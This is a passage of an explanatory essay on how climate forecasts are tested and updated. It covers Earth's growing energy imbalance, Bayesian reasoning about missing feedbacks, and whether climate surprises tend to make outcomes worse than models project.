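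Volcanic eruptions can test climate forecasts within a few years. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, Hansen's group forecast that its haze would cool the world by about half a degree, and roughly that much cooling followed in 1992. When Brian Soden and colleagues later removed the water vapour feedback from a climate model, the model cooled much less than the planet had. But the haze cleared within a few years, too soon for the deep ocean to respond much, so the eruption tested fast feedbacks better than long-term sensitivity.

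Past climates can test a model under much larger changes than those in the recent record, as long as modellers didn't use them in tuning. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues simulated the last ice age with a recent American model that reproduced twentieth-century warming well and had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. The simulated ice age was about 11°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, roughly twice the cooling that the geological evidence indicates, because of a fault that did not show in the model's simulation of twentieth-century warming.

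Forecasters can also check intermediate indicators, such as ocean heat or the pattern of warming. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would cool the stratosphere, long before satellites observed this cooling. Climate models have done worse on the tropical Pacific, where the east has warmed less than they projected. That error matters even if the global average is right, because the pattern of surface warming affects how much heat the Earth loses to space (the "pattern effect").

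### Feedbacks that the record can miss

A good record so far can hide a substantial feedback that is already active. Take the hypothetical missing feedback of +0.3 W/m² per degree from earlier, which raises the long-term sensitivity from 3.4 to 4.6°C, or by 35%. While carbon dioxide is still rising, the ocean takes up heat and hides part of the difference. The warming at the time of doubling is approximately:

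warming = 3.93/(κ − λ)

Here κ is the heat the ocean takes up per degree of surface warming. The IPCC's estimate of 1.8°C of warming when CO₂ has doubled implies that κ is about 1.02. Changing λ from −1.16 to −0.86 raises the warming to 2.1°C, only 16% more. The 17 past projections had an average skill of 0.69, which means they missed by about 31% of the observed warming on average, so their record couldn't reveal a feedback of this size.

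The record provides even less evidence about how feedbacks change as the planet warms. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) gives the example of melting ice, a feedback that is much weaker in a climate too warm for sea ice. A model could therefore pass every test today and still project too much or too little warming later.

Past forecasting success is not evidence for or against a feedback that hasn't started. If a forecaster gives a 5% probability to a feedback that would begin at 2.5°C of warming, even a perfect record so far would leave that probability at 5%, because models with and without the feedback project the same temperatures until warming reaches 2.5°C.

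## How should an unexplained observation change the forecast?

The main current example of a measurement that disagrees with climate models is the Earth's energy imbalance. It rose from an average of 0.79 W/m² in 2006–2018 to 1.12 W/m² in 2013–2025 (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2026, *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*). Most climate models projected slower growth, and nobody has fully explained the difference. A forecaster has to decide how much this should raise the probability that the models lack something important.

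### Measuring the imbalance

NASA's CERES instruments measure from orbit how much sunlight the Earth reflects and how much heat it radiates, and a separate instrument measures the incoming sunlight. The imbalance, N, is a small difference between these large flows. A 1% error in the 239 W/m² of outgoing heat would be 2.4 W/m², more than the imbalance itself, and the raw satellite figures are off by several W/m².

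Scientists therefore take the average level of N from the ocean. Thousands of drifting robotic Argo floats measure its temperature, mostly down to 2,000 metres. Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues (2025) explain in *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* that the satellite average for July 2005 to June 2015 has to match the heat that the planet gained in those years, most of it in the ocean. The year-to-year changes come from the satellites. A constant error in the satellite instruments wouldn't affect the trend, but a slow drift would.

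Satellite measurements of gravity provide another check. Sea level rises because melting ice adds water and because water expands as it warms, but the satellites detect only the added water. *Improving global and regional ocean heat content* (2026) combines these measurements with sea level and Argo data to estimate an average ocean heat uptake of 0.62 W/m² for 2005–2024, which agrees well with CERES. This agreement supports the level of the imbalance more than its trend.

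In March 2026, 44 researchers met at Ringberg Castle in Bavaria to examine the trend in Earth's energy imbalance, N. They concluded that N grew by 0.3 to 0.5 W/m² per decade between 2005 and 2024, mainly because Earth has less cloud and less ice near the poles, and so absorbs more sunlight (Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, *Why is Earth's Energy Imbalance Growing?*, 2026). *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations* (Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase in absorbed sunlight at 0.86 W/m² per decade and the growth in N at 0.44. The difference of 0.42 is the increase in heat radiated to space, which is expected as the planet warms.

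### One run or many

Earth's energy imbalance reached 1.8 W/m² in 2023. Mauritsen and colleagues described this as twice what the models had predicted, and had little doubt that the growth had exceeded the natural fluctuations in the models. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2023 value was higher than in any of the models it used. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared the same satellite record with 239 runs of 30 models, and found that every annual value, including the one for 2023, fell within the range of the runs.

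The conclusion about 2023 changed largely because of the number of model runs. Myhre and colleagues used one run of each model for that comparison, so each model had only one sequence of natural fluctuations. If each run has a 2% chance of an imbalance as high as the one in 2023, the chance that at least one run reaches it is 45% with 30 independent runs and 99% with 239.

Neither result is very informative alone. If the real climate were one more run alongside 37 others, it would have about a 3% chance of being the highest. The fact that 2023 falls inside the range of 239 runs shows that the models can produce such a year, but not that they often do. Researchers also chose to study 2023 because it was a record, so it looks more surprising than a year chosen in advance would.

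Averages and trends over many years are a better test. Thirteen of the 30 models matched the average imbalance for 2001–2025, but only ten matched the trend. If a match instead means that the observed trend lies within the model's own margin of error, only six matched the trend. The averages agree better partly because the models' imbalance starts too high and ends too low, so the errors partly cancel.

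Some matches are also accidental. The runs use historical forcing up to 2014 and an assumed scenario after that, and in the South Korean model KACE-1-0-G the imbalance jumps at the switch. That jump is probably why its trend is close to the observed one. In the American model CESM2, the imbalance instead drops in 2015, apparently because the scenario includes more volcanic haze than there really was. Without that drop, its trend would be about twice as large.

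Using more runs makes 2023 look much less anomalous, but the models still fall short of the observed trend. In February 2026, Seiji Yukimoto and colleagues found a similar shortfall in 15 models. According to Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* (2026), those models underestimated how much sunlight Earth absorbed, especially between 2010 and 2024, and changing the emissions scenario didn't correct the error.

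### What could have darkened the planet

A rough budget shows how much of the trend needs explaining. Carbon dioxide rose by 3.8% between 2019 and 2025, which adds a forcing of 3.93 × log₂(1.038), or 0.21 W/m², in six years. That is 0.35 per decade. Myhre and colleagues put the effect of declining aerosols at about 0.16 per decade. The planet warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, and with the IPCC's λ of −1.16 this should have reduced N by 0.23. Adding these gives:

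0.35 + 0.16 − 0.23 = 0.28 W/m² per decade

Methane and other greenhouse gases might raise the total to 0.32. That leaves about 0.12 of the measured 0.44 unexplained, though at the low end of the Ringberg range nothing would be unexplained. The unexplained part would be larger if feedbacks have recently been more stabilising than −1.16, as the pattern effect suggests.

Cleaner air could explain the gap if it added 0.28 per decade instead of 0.16. Brian Soden of the University of Miami told the Ringberg meeting that the global trend in aerosols is close to zero, because smoke from wildfires and volcanic haze in the southern hemisphere have offset cleaner air in the north. Others showed data in which aerosols explained up to a third of the growth in N. The journalist von Brackel (2026) reports in *Die Beschleunigung* that the participants agreed only that aerosols don't seem to be the main cause.

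Yukimoto suspects that the models get the effect of aerosols on clouds wrong. Ceppi and colleagues found little evidence of this in low clouds, whose decline accounted for 0.22 of the 0.44 W/m² per decade. They attributed 0.09 of that to the clouds' response to warming, 0.05 to a direct effect of greenhouse gases on clouds and only 0.03 to aerosols. Natural variability contributed 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.08, and about 0.05 remained unexplained. Climate models can produce a low-cloud trend of this size, so Ceppi and colleagues think any error in the models is probably elsewhere. But they tested only a few models, several of which have high climate sensitivities.

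A higher sensitivity is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. With the forcing in the rough budget, λ would have to be about −0.56, which implies a sensitivity of 7°C. Evidence from past climates counts heavily against a value that high. The imbalance is also evidence against low values. Myhre and colleagues found that the overall trend in N barely constrains sensitivity, but that models with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less could not match the separate trends in sunlight and heat. A sensitivity of 2.5°C would fit only if the models underestimated the effect of declining aerosols by at least 50%. Bimpiri and colleagues used the average imbalance instead and found that it favoured models with sensitivities between 3 and 5°C.

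Bimpiri and colleagues lean towards natural variability or errors in the forcing as the explanation for the steep trend in Earth's energy imbalance. In the early 2000s, La Niña conditions kept the eastern Pacific cool and cloudy, so it reflected more sunlight and reduced the imbalance. The eastern Pacific later warmed. If the imbalance was unusually low at the start of the record and unusually high at the end, the measured trend would be steeper than the long-term rate, and the early years would be as unusual as the recent ones.

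### The heat of 2023 and 2024

Record heat accompanied the record imbalance. The average temperature was about 1.55°C above the late nineteenth-century level in 2024, partly because of a strong El Niño, and 1.43°C above it in 2025 (ten Brinke, 2026, *Global warming continues to accelerate; the oceans trap most of the heat*). Mauritsen and colleagues caution against attributing the heat of 2023 to that year's extra energy, because one year's temperature depends more on energy from earlier years, natural fluctuations and any sudden change in forcing.

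Earth's energy imbalance started to fall in the second half of 2023 and kept falling in 2024, as it should in a stable climate after a burst of warming.

The jump in temperature from 2022 to 2023 was unusual, but how unusual depends on which years one compares it with. In 2024 the climate scientist Shiv Priyam Raghuraman and colleagues looked for jumps as large in models with no change in forcing. They occurred in 1.6% of all years, but in 10.3% of years when an El Niño followed a long La Niña, as it did in 2023. A forecaster who ignores the preceding La Niña would therefore consider the same jump less than a sixth as likely.

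The latest measurements don't suggest that the anomaly has gone away. The World Meteorological Organization reported in November 2026 that Earth's energy imbalance had reached its highest observed level in 2025 and may have risen again in 2026 (EconoTimes' *WMO Says Earth's Energy Imbalance Set a 2025 Record* (2026)). But 2023 is still the highest complete year in the CERES record. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) reports that the global temperature from January to September 2026 averaged 1.47°C above its late nineteenth-century level, and that forecasters expect the current El Niño to reach record strength by December.

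### How earlier anomalies ended

In the 1990s, John Christy and Roy Spencer's record of satellite microwave measurements seemed to show the lower atmosphere cooling slightly while the surface warmed. Some critics of climate models took this as evidence that the models were badly wrong. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that the satellites had been losing height, which created false cooling. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found an error in the correction for the satellites' drift to different times of day. Christy and Spencer's record now shows warming of about 0.15°C per decade, though the dispute about the tropics continues.

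In 2006 John Lyman, Josh Willis and Gregory Johnson reported that the upper ocean had lost a large amount of heat between 2003 and 2005. Yet sea level was still rising, and satellites showed no matching loss of energy. Willis and his colleagues then found that some Argo floats had matched temperatures to the wrong depths, which made the ocean look too cold. An older type of disposable probe had also made earlier years look too warm. The sharp cooling disappeared when they removed the faulty data.

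The slowdown in surface warming after 1998 was partly real. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a rate of 0.05°C per decade for 1998–2012, less than half the rate since 1951, and 111 of 114 model runs showed faster warming. Apart from the bias in sea temperature measurements, the main datasets had poor coverage of the Arctic, which was warming quickly. Strong trade winds in the Pacific were also pushing heat below the surface, and small volcanic eruptions and a weaker sun had made the forcing slightly smaller than in the models. Rapid warming from 2014 then closed much of the gap between the models and observations.

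None of these anomalies turned out to be a missing feedback, but the ozone hole was a real anomaly, and four cases are far too few to calculate a rate. The record may also be biased in the models' favour. Scientists look harder for mistakes in a surprising result than in an expected one, as Birge noticed with the speed of light, so they are less likely to find an error that makes the data agree with the models.

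Measurement error is less likely this time because ocean measurements also show faster heating, and the gap has lasted much longer than the apparent ocean cooling did. Norman Loeb, who leads the CERES work at NASA, told von Brackel that he first saw the measurements fall outside the models' range about 15 years ago. He checked for an error, found none and hoped the values would return to normal. The slowdown is a closer precedent, because in both cases researchers suspect that the Pacific temporarily changed a trend.

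### How much to update

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the models lack an important process, divided by its probability if they don't. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% probability that such a process is missing, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks growth in N as fast as observed has a 40% chance if a process is missing and a 10% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 4, and multiplying the odds by it gives 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. It is still much more likely that no important process is missing.

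The likelihood ratio is the disputed part, because nobody has measured either of the probabilities in it. Ten of the 30 models in Bimpiri and colleagues' study matched the observed trend by one test and six by another, which might suggest a 33% or 20% chance of seeing that trend if no process is missing. These shares aren't real probabilities, though, because the models aren't a random sample. Someone who agrees with Mauritsen and colleagues that the growth has left the range of natural fluctuations might put the chance at 2%. If the chance of the trend with a missing process stays at 40%, the final probability that a process is missing is 6%, 10% or 51%, respectively.

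The 40% is even harder to defend because the catch-all hypothesis has no clear likelihood. The observation supports only those unidentified processes that would speed up the growth in N.

The answer also depends on what counts as "missing". If the models include aerosols but have their effect wrong, that is a known unknown. The calculation above treats the models as either complete and accurate or lacking a process, and so leaves out this possibility. The table adds it, with invented probabilities:

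| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the observed trend | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are about right and natural variability steepened the trend | 60% | 10% | 27% |
| A known process is wrong in the models | 35% | 40% | 64% |
| An important process is missing | 5% | 40% | 9% |

The probability of a missing process now rises only to 9%, although the observation is still four times as likely if a process is missing as it is if the models are accurate and the trend is natural variability. Most of the increase in the probability that the models are wrong comes from errors in known processes, which explain the trend equally well and were more probable to begin with. In this example, the forecaster should become much less confident in the models but only slightly more worried about an unknown unknown.

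A forecaster also risks counting the same evidence twice. The trend in N and the record heat aren't independent, because the same changes in clouds or in the Pacific could have contributed to both. A forecaster who treated them as independent and updated on each with a ratio of 4 would reach 46%.

### What each cause would mean for the forecast

The same anomaly can raise the long-term forecast or leave it alone, depending on its cause. Sherwood and colleagues' figures for the measured warming, which include a rise in N of 0.6 W/m², gave a sensitivity of about 3.3°C. If N had risen by 0.8 instead, the calculation would be:

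sensitivity = 4.0 × 1.03/(1.83 − 0.8) = 4.0°C

Raising the sensitivity from 3.3°C to 4.0°C is the right correction if weaker stabilising feedbacks caused the extra 0.2. But if declining aerosols caused it, the forcing is also 0.2 higher, at 2.03, and the sensitivity goes back to 3.3°C. If a natural fluctuation caused it, the 4.0°C is an error that will disappear when the fluctuation ends.

The calculation for aerosols assumes that scientists had underestimated only the recent decline in aerosols. If aerosols had been offsetting more greenhouse warming all along, past net forcing was smaller than scientists thought and climate sensitivity is higher. This is part of James Hansen's argument that sensitivity is well above the IPCC's best estimate.

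The forecast for the next decade or two depends less on the cause. Energy that has already entered the ocean will keep affecting the surface, and cleaner air would warm the planet whether or not the feedbacks are stronger than expected. A forecaster could therefore reasonably raise the near-term forecast now and widen the range for 2100, mainly on the high side, without moving its centre much.

### Measurements that could separate the causes

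Many explanations can produce the right total. The Ringberg participants therefore want any explanation to match the separate changes in sunlight and heat, in clear and cloudy skies, and in each region. The candidate causes should differ in where they appear and in what happens next:

| Cause | Where the change should appear | What should happen to N |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | Mainly the northern hemisphere, in clear skies as well as clouds | Growth slows as pollution levels off |
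| Clouds responding to warming | Especially the middle latitudes and tropical regions of sinking air | The contribution grows as the planet warms |
| Less snow and ice | Mainly near the poles, including in clear skies | The contribution grows until little ice is left to melt |
| Natural variability | Regions that follow the pattern of sea temperatures, especially the Pacific | Growth stalls or partly reverses |
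| Drift in the satellites | Satellite data but not ocean heat | The two records move apart |

Yukimoto told Live Science that growth in the imbalance should slow if aerosols are responsible, but a strong cloud feedback could keep increasing it. He added that his group's results count against a strong cloud feedback. Ceppi and colleagues, however, estimated that the response of low clouds to warming contributed three times as much as aerosols did, which supports a strong feedback, though their estimate doesn't include other clouds.

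The current El Niño will provide some evidence, because the planet should again radiate more heat as the surface warms. If the imbalance stays high afterwards, a temporary fluctuation becomes a less likely explanation. But one event won't establish the size of the feedbacks, because satellite estimates of λ can change greatly when researchers add a year or two of data.

Researchers at Ringberg also proposed aircraft and other field measurements of clouds and aerosols, along with simulations that resolve features about a kilometre across. Computers can now run such simulations for the whole CERES period. If a detailed model reproduced the regional changes when given the observed sea temperatures and aerosols, researchers could remove one cause at a time and see which part of the trend disappeared.

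These tests need an unbroken satellite record. The CERES instruments are ageing, and NASA plans to launch a successor, Libera, in 2027. Mauritsen and colleagues expect Libera to be the only such instrument in orbit within a decade, and found no formal plans for a replacement. New instruments have to overlap with old ones because their absolute errors are several watts, far larger than the trend. After a gap, scientists would have to use ocean heat measurements to reconnect the records, so they could no longer use those measurements as a fully independent check for satellite drift.

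## Do climate surprises tend to make things worse than forecast?

In *What surprises lurk within the climate system?*, Hayhoe and Kopp (2016) expect surprises to bring more change than the models project, and think the risk grows the further and faster the climate changes. Undiscovered effects might instead roughly cancel, with some warming the planet and others cooling it.

Even if each undiscovered effect is as likely to cool as to warm, the effects won't cancel completely. Ten feedbacks of 0.1 W/m² per degree with random signs would typically add up to about 0.3 in one direction or the other, because the typical total grows with the square root of the number of effects.

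"Worse" could mean that a missing feedback amplifies warming, that the planet ends up warmer than forecast, or that people suffer more damage than expected. These don't have to happen together. For example, a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would cool northern Europe but still do great harm there.

### Even odds on feedbacks, uneven warming

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, showed how evenly balanced uncertainty about feedbacks produces lopsided uncertainty about warming. They used the formula that Lindzen used for the iris, sensitivity = 1.2/(1 − f), and illustrated it with a bell curve for f, centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13. An f of 0.65 corresponds to a λ of about −1.16, so the earlier example of a missing feedback shows the same effect:

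| Undiscovered feedback (W/m² per °C) | λ | Long-term warming from doubled CO2 (°C) | Warming at the time of doubling (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | −0.86 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| None | −1.16 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| −0.3 | −1.46 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The formula makes high surprises larger than low ones, but not more common. The positive feedback adds about 1.2°C in the long term, while the negative one removes only about 0.7°C. If the two are equally likely, the average outcome is 3.6°C, slightly above the forecast of 3.4°C, but warming is still as likely to end up below 3.4°C as above it. Roe and Baker likewise found that half of their whole curve is below the sensitivity that the central f implies, however uncertain f is.

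The effect is also much weaker this century. At the time of doubling, the positive feedback has added 0.3°C and the negative one has removed 0.2°C. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) similarly argues that very high warming would take the longest to develop.

Critics are partly right that the result depends on assuming a bell curve for f. Roe and Baker acknowledge that the extreme tail comes from that choice, and their curve gives a 0.4% chance to values of f above 1, which would mean runaway warming. But the lopsidedness comes from the division, and it also appears in the example with ±0.3, which doesn't use a bell curve.

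Roe and Armour tested how much the shape of the curve matters. With the bell curve, sensitivity has a median of 3.4°C, with a 5% chance that it is below 2.1°C and a 5% chance that it is above 8.6°C. The upper end is four times as far from the median as the lower end. A moderate skew in f towards low values would cut that ratio to two, but only a very strong skew would make the two distances equal. Roe and Armour see little reason to expect a skew that strong, because estimates of past forcing, which limit f, are roughly symmetrical.

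Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, objected that the result holds only for an essentially linear climate, in which feedbacks don't change as the planet warms. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, replied that linearity is a fair assumption except for exotic and improbable events. The skew would be smaller if feedbacks became more stabilising with warming, but in most models they become less stabilising. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues found that in 13 of 14 models, each doubling of carbon dioxide causes more warming than the last.

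*Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* (Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau, 2009) accepts the skew but disputes Roe and Baker's claim that learning more about feedbacks would barely narrow the range. That claim relied on the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C, which stays at about 18% when the standard deviation of f falls from 0.20 to 0.10. But the chance of a sensitivity above 8°C falls from about 16% to 2%. Research on known feedbacks can therefore make the largest surprises much less likely.

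The IPCC's very likely range of 2 to 5°C, around a best estimate of 3°C, already includes this skew toward higher warming. Showing that surprises will be worse than that forecast requires evidence that the feedbacks missing from it tend to amplify warming.

### Which way do the models err?

The main evidence that climate surprises tend to make things worse than forecast comes from hot past climates, which models have generally simulated as too cool. Besides the Eocene, Kopp and colleagues cite the middle Miocene, about 15 million years ago, when the planet was about 8°C warmer than before industrialisation. Yet carbon dioxide was only around 400 ppm, according to the evidence available to them. They concluded, with medium confidence, that models are more likely to underestimate long-term change than overestimate it.

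The Miocene figures are questionable. Geography and vegetation explain about a third of the warmth. If carbon dioxide caused the rest, each doubling would have to add about 10°C, far more than is consistent with evidence from other periods. Missing feedbacks could explain some of this discrepancy, but so could an error in the carbon dioxide estimate, and later reconstructions generally give a higher level.

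Some newer models make the opposite error. In 2019, Zhu's group came close to reproducing the Eocene climate with one model. In 2020, they ran its successor and got tropical land hotter than 55°C, which doesn't fit the fossil evidence. The same model later simulated an ice age that was far too cold. Hausfather found that the newest models, on average, have also warmed too fast since 1970. Yet the Earth's energy imbalance has grown faster than most of these models projected, which suggests an error the other way. Recent evidence therefore doesn't show that models err consistently in one direction.

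In *Built for stability*, Valdes (2011) argues that climate models are too stable. He examined four kinds of abrupt change in the past. For two of them, the burst of warming about 56 million years ago and the drying of the Sahara about 5,500 years ago, models couldn't reproduce the climate before the change, so they had no realistic starting point for simulating it.

The other two happened repeatedly during the last ice age, and modellers could reproduce them only by adding more fresh water than the evidence suggests. In the first, fresh water entering the North Atlantic at 0.1 to 0.2 million cubic metres per second seems to have been enough to shut down the overturning circulation. Modellers usually had to add about 1 million cubic metres per second to shut it down. With realistic amounts, the simulated circulation generally weakened by only about 30% and recovered too slowly. In the second,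 Greenland warmed by up to 8°C within a few decades. To simulate the last of these warmings, modellers had to add meltwater for thousands of years longer than the geological evidence suggests.

The evidence about the size of these pushes could be wrong, and Valdes wants scientists to check it. Models have also improved since 2011. Some models in Angevaare and Drijfhout's catalogue showed an overturning collapse, and in 2021 Peter Hopcroft and Valdes simulated a green Sahara after adjusting a model to fit evidence from the past.

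If climate models are too stable, that also doesn't show whether their forecasts of global temperature are too high or too low. In *Testing climate models*, a post on the blog Klimazwiebel, eduardo (2011) asked whether Valdes's argument means that climate change will be worse than the models predict, and answered, "we do not know". The argument is a better reason to expect more abrupt regional changes than to expect a higher climate sensitivity.

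### Erring on the side of least drama

Even if models had no bias, scientists might choose cautious numbers when they summarise the evidence. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones because scientists value restraint.

Critics reinforce scientists' habit of caution by attacking them for false alarms. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Late winter was warmer than they expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of causing panic. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for understating a threat.

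Their evidence about forecasts comes from a few reviews that compared projections with outcomes. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Other reviews found that Arctic sea ice was melting faster than the models had projected. But the IPCC's first report had projected too much warming and sea-level rise.

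The reviews are less independent than Brysse and colleagues suggest. They used many of the same measurements, and the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf led one and co-wrote another. Two of the examples also look different now. One is Arctic summer sea ice, which reached record lows in 2007 and 2012. In 2025, Mark England and colleagues reported no statistically significant decline in its September area since 2005. They found that models often produce such pauses, and its extent is still far below that of the 1980s.

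The other example is emissions. In 2009 they were close to the IPCC's highest scenario, but their growth has since slowed. The researchers designing scenarios for the next generation of models now consider the previous highest scenario implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper and governments have adopted climate policies. This is good news about warming, but it isn't evidence about feedbacks in either direction.

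### What happened to sea-level forecasts

Sea level is the best-documented case of forecasts that seem to have been too cautious. Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, collected projections from 74 studies. Upper estimates for this century ran from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s and fell to between 0.6 and 0.9 metres by 2007. Since 2013 they have spread out again, from 0.5 to 2.5 metres. The IPCC's ranges followed part of the same pattern:

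| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 (m) | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 1996 | 0.13–0.94 | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 | 90% ranges across scenarios, without faster ice flow |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 | "Likely" ranges across scenarios |

Garner and colleagues suggest that the narrowing before 2007 was premature, because observations then showed the ice sheets changing faster than expected. They also found that, for high emissions, most upper estimates from individual studies exceeded the IPCC's. Part of that gap arises because the IPCC's "likely" range leaves out about the top sixth of outcomes, while many studies report the 95th percentile. The gap alone doesn't show that the IPCC was too low, because the studies' estimates are predictions too.

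Comparing projections with measurements is a better test. In 1996 the IPCC's central projection was that the sea would rise almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. It rose 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which describes research from 2025. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 centimetre, which offset much of the error.

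More recent projections may instead overestimate how much ice loss raises sea level. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections agreed with measurements over 96% of the ocean's area but tended to overestimate the rise caused by water added to the ocean. So although the sea-level record shows that forecasters missed an important change in the ice sheets, it doesn't show that today's forecasts are still too low.

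### Ice cliffs and methane

The highest recent estimates of sea-level rise depend heavily on one hypothesis, marine ice-cliff instability. Floating ice shelves surround much of Antarctica. If one collapses, it can expose a cliff so tall that the ice breaks under its own weight, which exposes another tall cliff behind it. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard included this process in a model, which projected that Antarctica would add a metre or more to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions.

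Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) noted in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability* that all projections of marine ice cliff instability had come from a single model. They tested the process in three other models, and Thwaites Glacier, the main concern in West Antarctica, did not retreat further this century. When they forced the simulated glacier back to expose a taller cliff, the ice thinned and flowed faster, and the cliff stabilised.

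*The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea* (2026) shows that, under the rule behind the high projections, slow-moving ice retreats wherever its cliffs are over 80 metres tall. The real ice sheet has such cliffs today, but they aren't retreating in this way.

Thwaites could still lose a lot of ice by other routes, as Morlighem stressed in Scientific American. By 2067 it could lose 180 to 200 billion tonnes a year, almost as much as all of Antarctica loses now, according to CPOM's *How satellite altimetry is improving projections of Antarctic ice loss* (2026). That would raise the sea by about half a millimetre a year. Today's warming may already have committed about 40% of West Antarctica's ice to melting over much longer periods, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins*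 (2026). So the newest evidence makes a sudden collapse this century less likely but does little to reduce the long-term threat.

Fears of a sudden methane release have weakened more. Methane hydrates, an icy mixture of gas and water under the seabed, hold an estimated 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon. In 2013 Gail Whiteman, Chris Hope and Peter Wadhams calculated that a release of 50 billion tonnes of methane off Siberia would cost the world $60 trillion. Fifty billion tonnes is about 140 years of human methane emissions at today's rate. But Kopp and colleagues report that hydrates are breaking down in places with little of the gas reaching the air, and that plausible releases over the next century are only a fraction of present human emissions. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that hydrates would noticeably change the path of emissions this century.

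Thawing permafrost is a slower but more serious source of carbon. Permafrost holds 1,300 to 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, and Kopp and colleagues estimate that 5 to 15% of it, or 65 to 240 billion tonnes, is vulnerable to release this century. That equals roughly 6 to 20 years of today's carbon dioxide emissions. Many standard simulations leave this feedback out, and adding it would raise their warming projections. The case that omitted effects lean towards more warming is therefore stronger for effects scientists know they have left out than for effects nobody has identified.

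### From warming to damage

Surprises can make average damage worse than forecast even if missing feedbacks are as likely to reduce warming as to increase it. If damage grows with the square of warming, it is 11.5 in arbitrary units at 3.4°C. A missing feedback of +0.3 raises it to 20.9, and one of −0.3 lowers it to 7.2. If the two are equally likely, the average is about 14, over a fifth more than the forecast without either feedback. The exact figure depends on the assumption that damage grows with the square of warming, but the average will rise whenever each extra degree does more harm than the one before.

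Another reason, according to Hayhoe and Kopp, is that people have designed buildings, flood defences and farms for the climate of the past, so a large change in almost any direction can do damage. Several changes can also combine. When Hurricane Sandy hit the eastern United States in 2012, a higher sea level and a high tide added to the storm surge, while high pressure over Greenland steered the storm towards a heavily built-up coast. Each of these effects was already known, but together they did more harm than they would have done separately.

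Some surprises reduce harm. Solar power became cheap much faster than most forecasters expected, and people can adapt to slow changes. Kopp and colleagues note that some extremes could partly offset each other. The case for expecting surprises to make things worse is therefore strongest for sudden physical changes that leave little time to adapt. It is weaker for the overall damage over a century, which depends heavily on what people do.

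### Is either list a fair sample?

Hand-picked examples don't show how often climate forecasts err in each direction, because people choose them after learning how the forecasts turned out. The ozone hole, the ice sheets and the record energy imbalance support the claim that surprises make things worse, while the models that predicted too much warming, the methane release that hasn't happened and the ice cliffs that haven't collapsed count against it.

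Alarming surprises also get more attention, which could easily make surprises seem to be bad news more often than they are. Suppose half of all forecast revisions make the outlook worse and half make it better. If researchers write about 80% of the bad revisions and 40% of the good ones, two-thirds of the revisions they write about will be bad. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that their reviews cover only a small share of all climate projections, chosen from topics prominent in public debate.

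The result of a review also depends on when it is done. Someone who checked the sea-ice forecasts in 2012 would have found that they seriously underestimated ice loss, while someone who looked only at the trend since 2005 might suspect that they overestimated it. Selection also affects the lists of failed disaster predictions that critics of climate science collect, since many of those predictions came from campaigners or single studies rather than assessments.

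### A count that would settle it

A pre-registered count would avoid much of this selection, because researchers would publish their rules before they knew the results. They could start with every numerical projection and estimate in the IPCC's 2021 summaries and compare each with the matching figure in the next report or with later measurements. Before that report comes out, they would have to decide which direction counts as worse for each quantity and how to treat changes in definitions or emissions scenarios.

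A tally of climate surprises should have separate counts for feedbacks, physical changes such as warming and sea level, and damage, and should include the reason each number changed. The reason matters because an effect that was missing from the 2021 report bears directly on undiscovered causes, while a better measurement of cloud feedback revises a known unknown.

The size of each revision matters as much as its direction. If the range of possible outcomes extends further above the central estimate than below it, a well-calibrated forecaster could make many small downward revisions and a few large upward ones that cancel out on average. That forecaster would look too pessimistic to someone who counted only the direction of revisions, and too optimistic to someone who looked only at the largest ones.

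If revisions were equally likely to go either way, 33 or more out of 50 independent revisions would go the same way only about 3% of the time. Fifty is therefore enough to detect a strong lean, but researchers would need about 200 to have a good chance of detecting a 60–40 split. The IPCC's reports contain plenty of numbers, but many depend on the same models or ice sheets. Researchers would have to group those together, so a first count could probably confirm or exclude only a strong lean.

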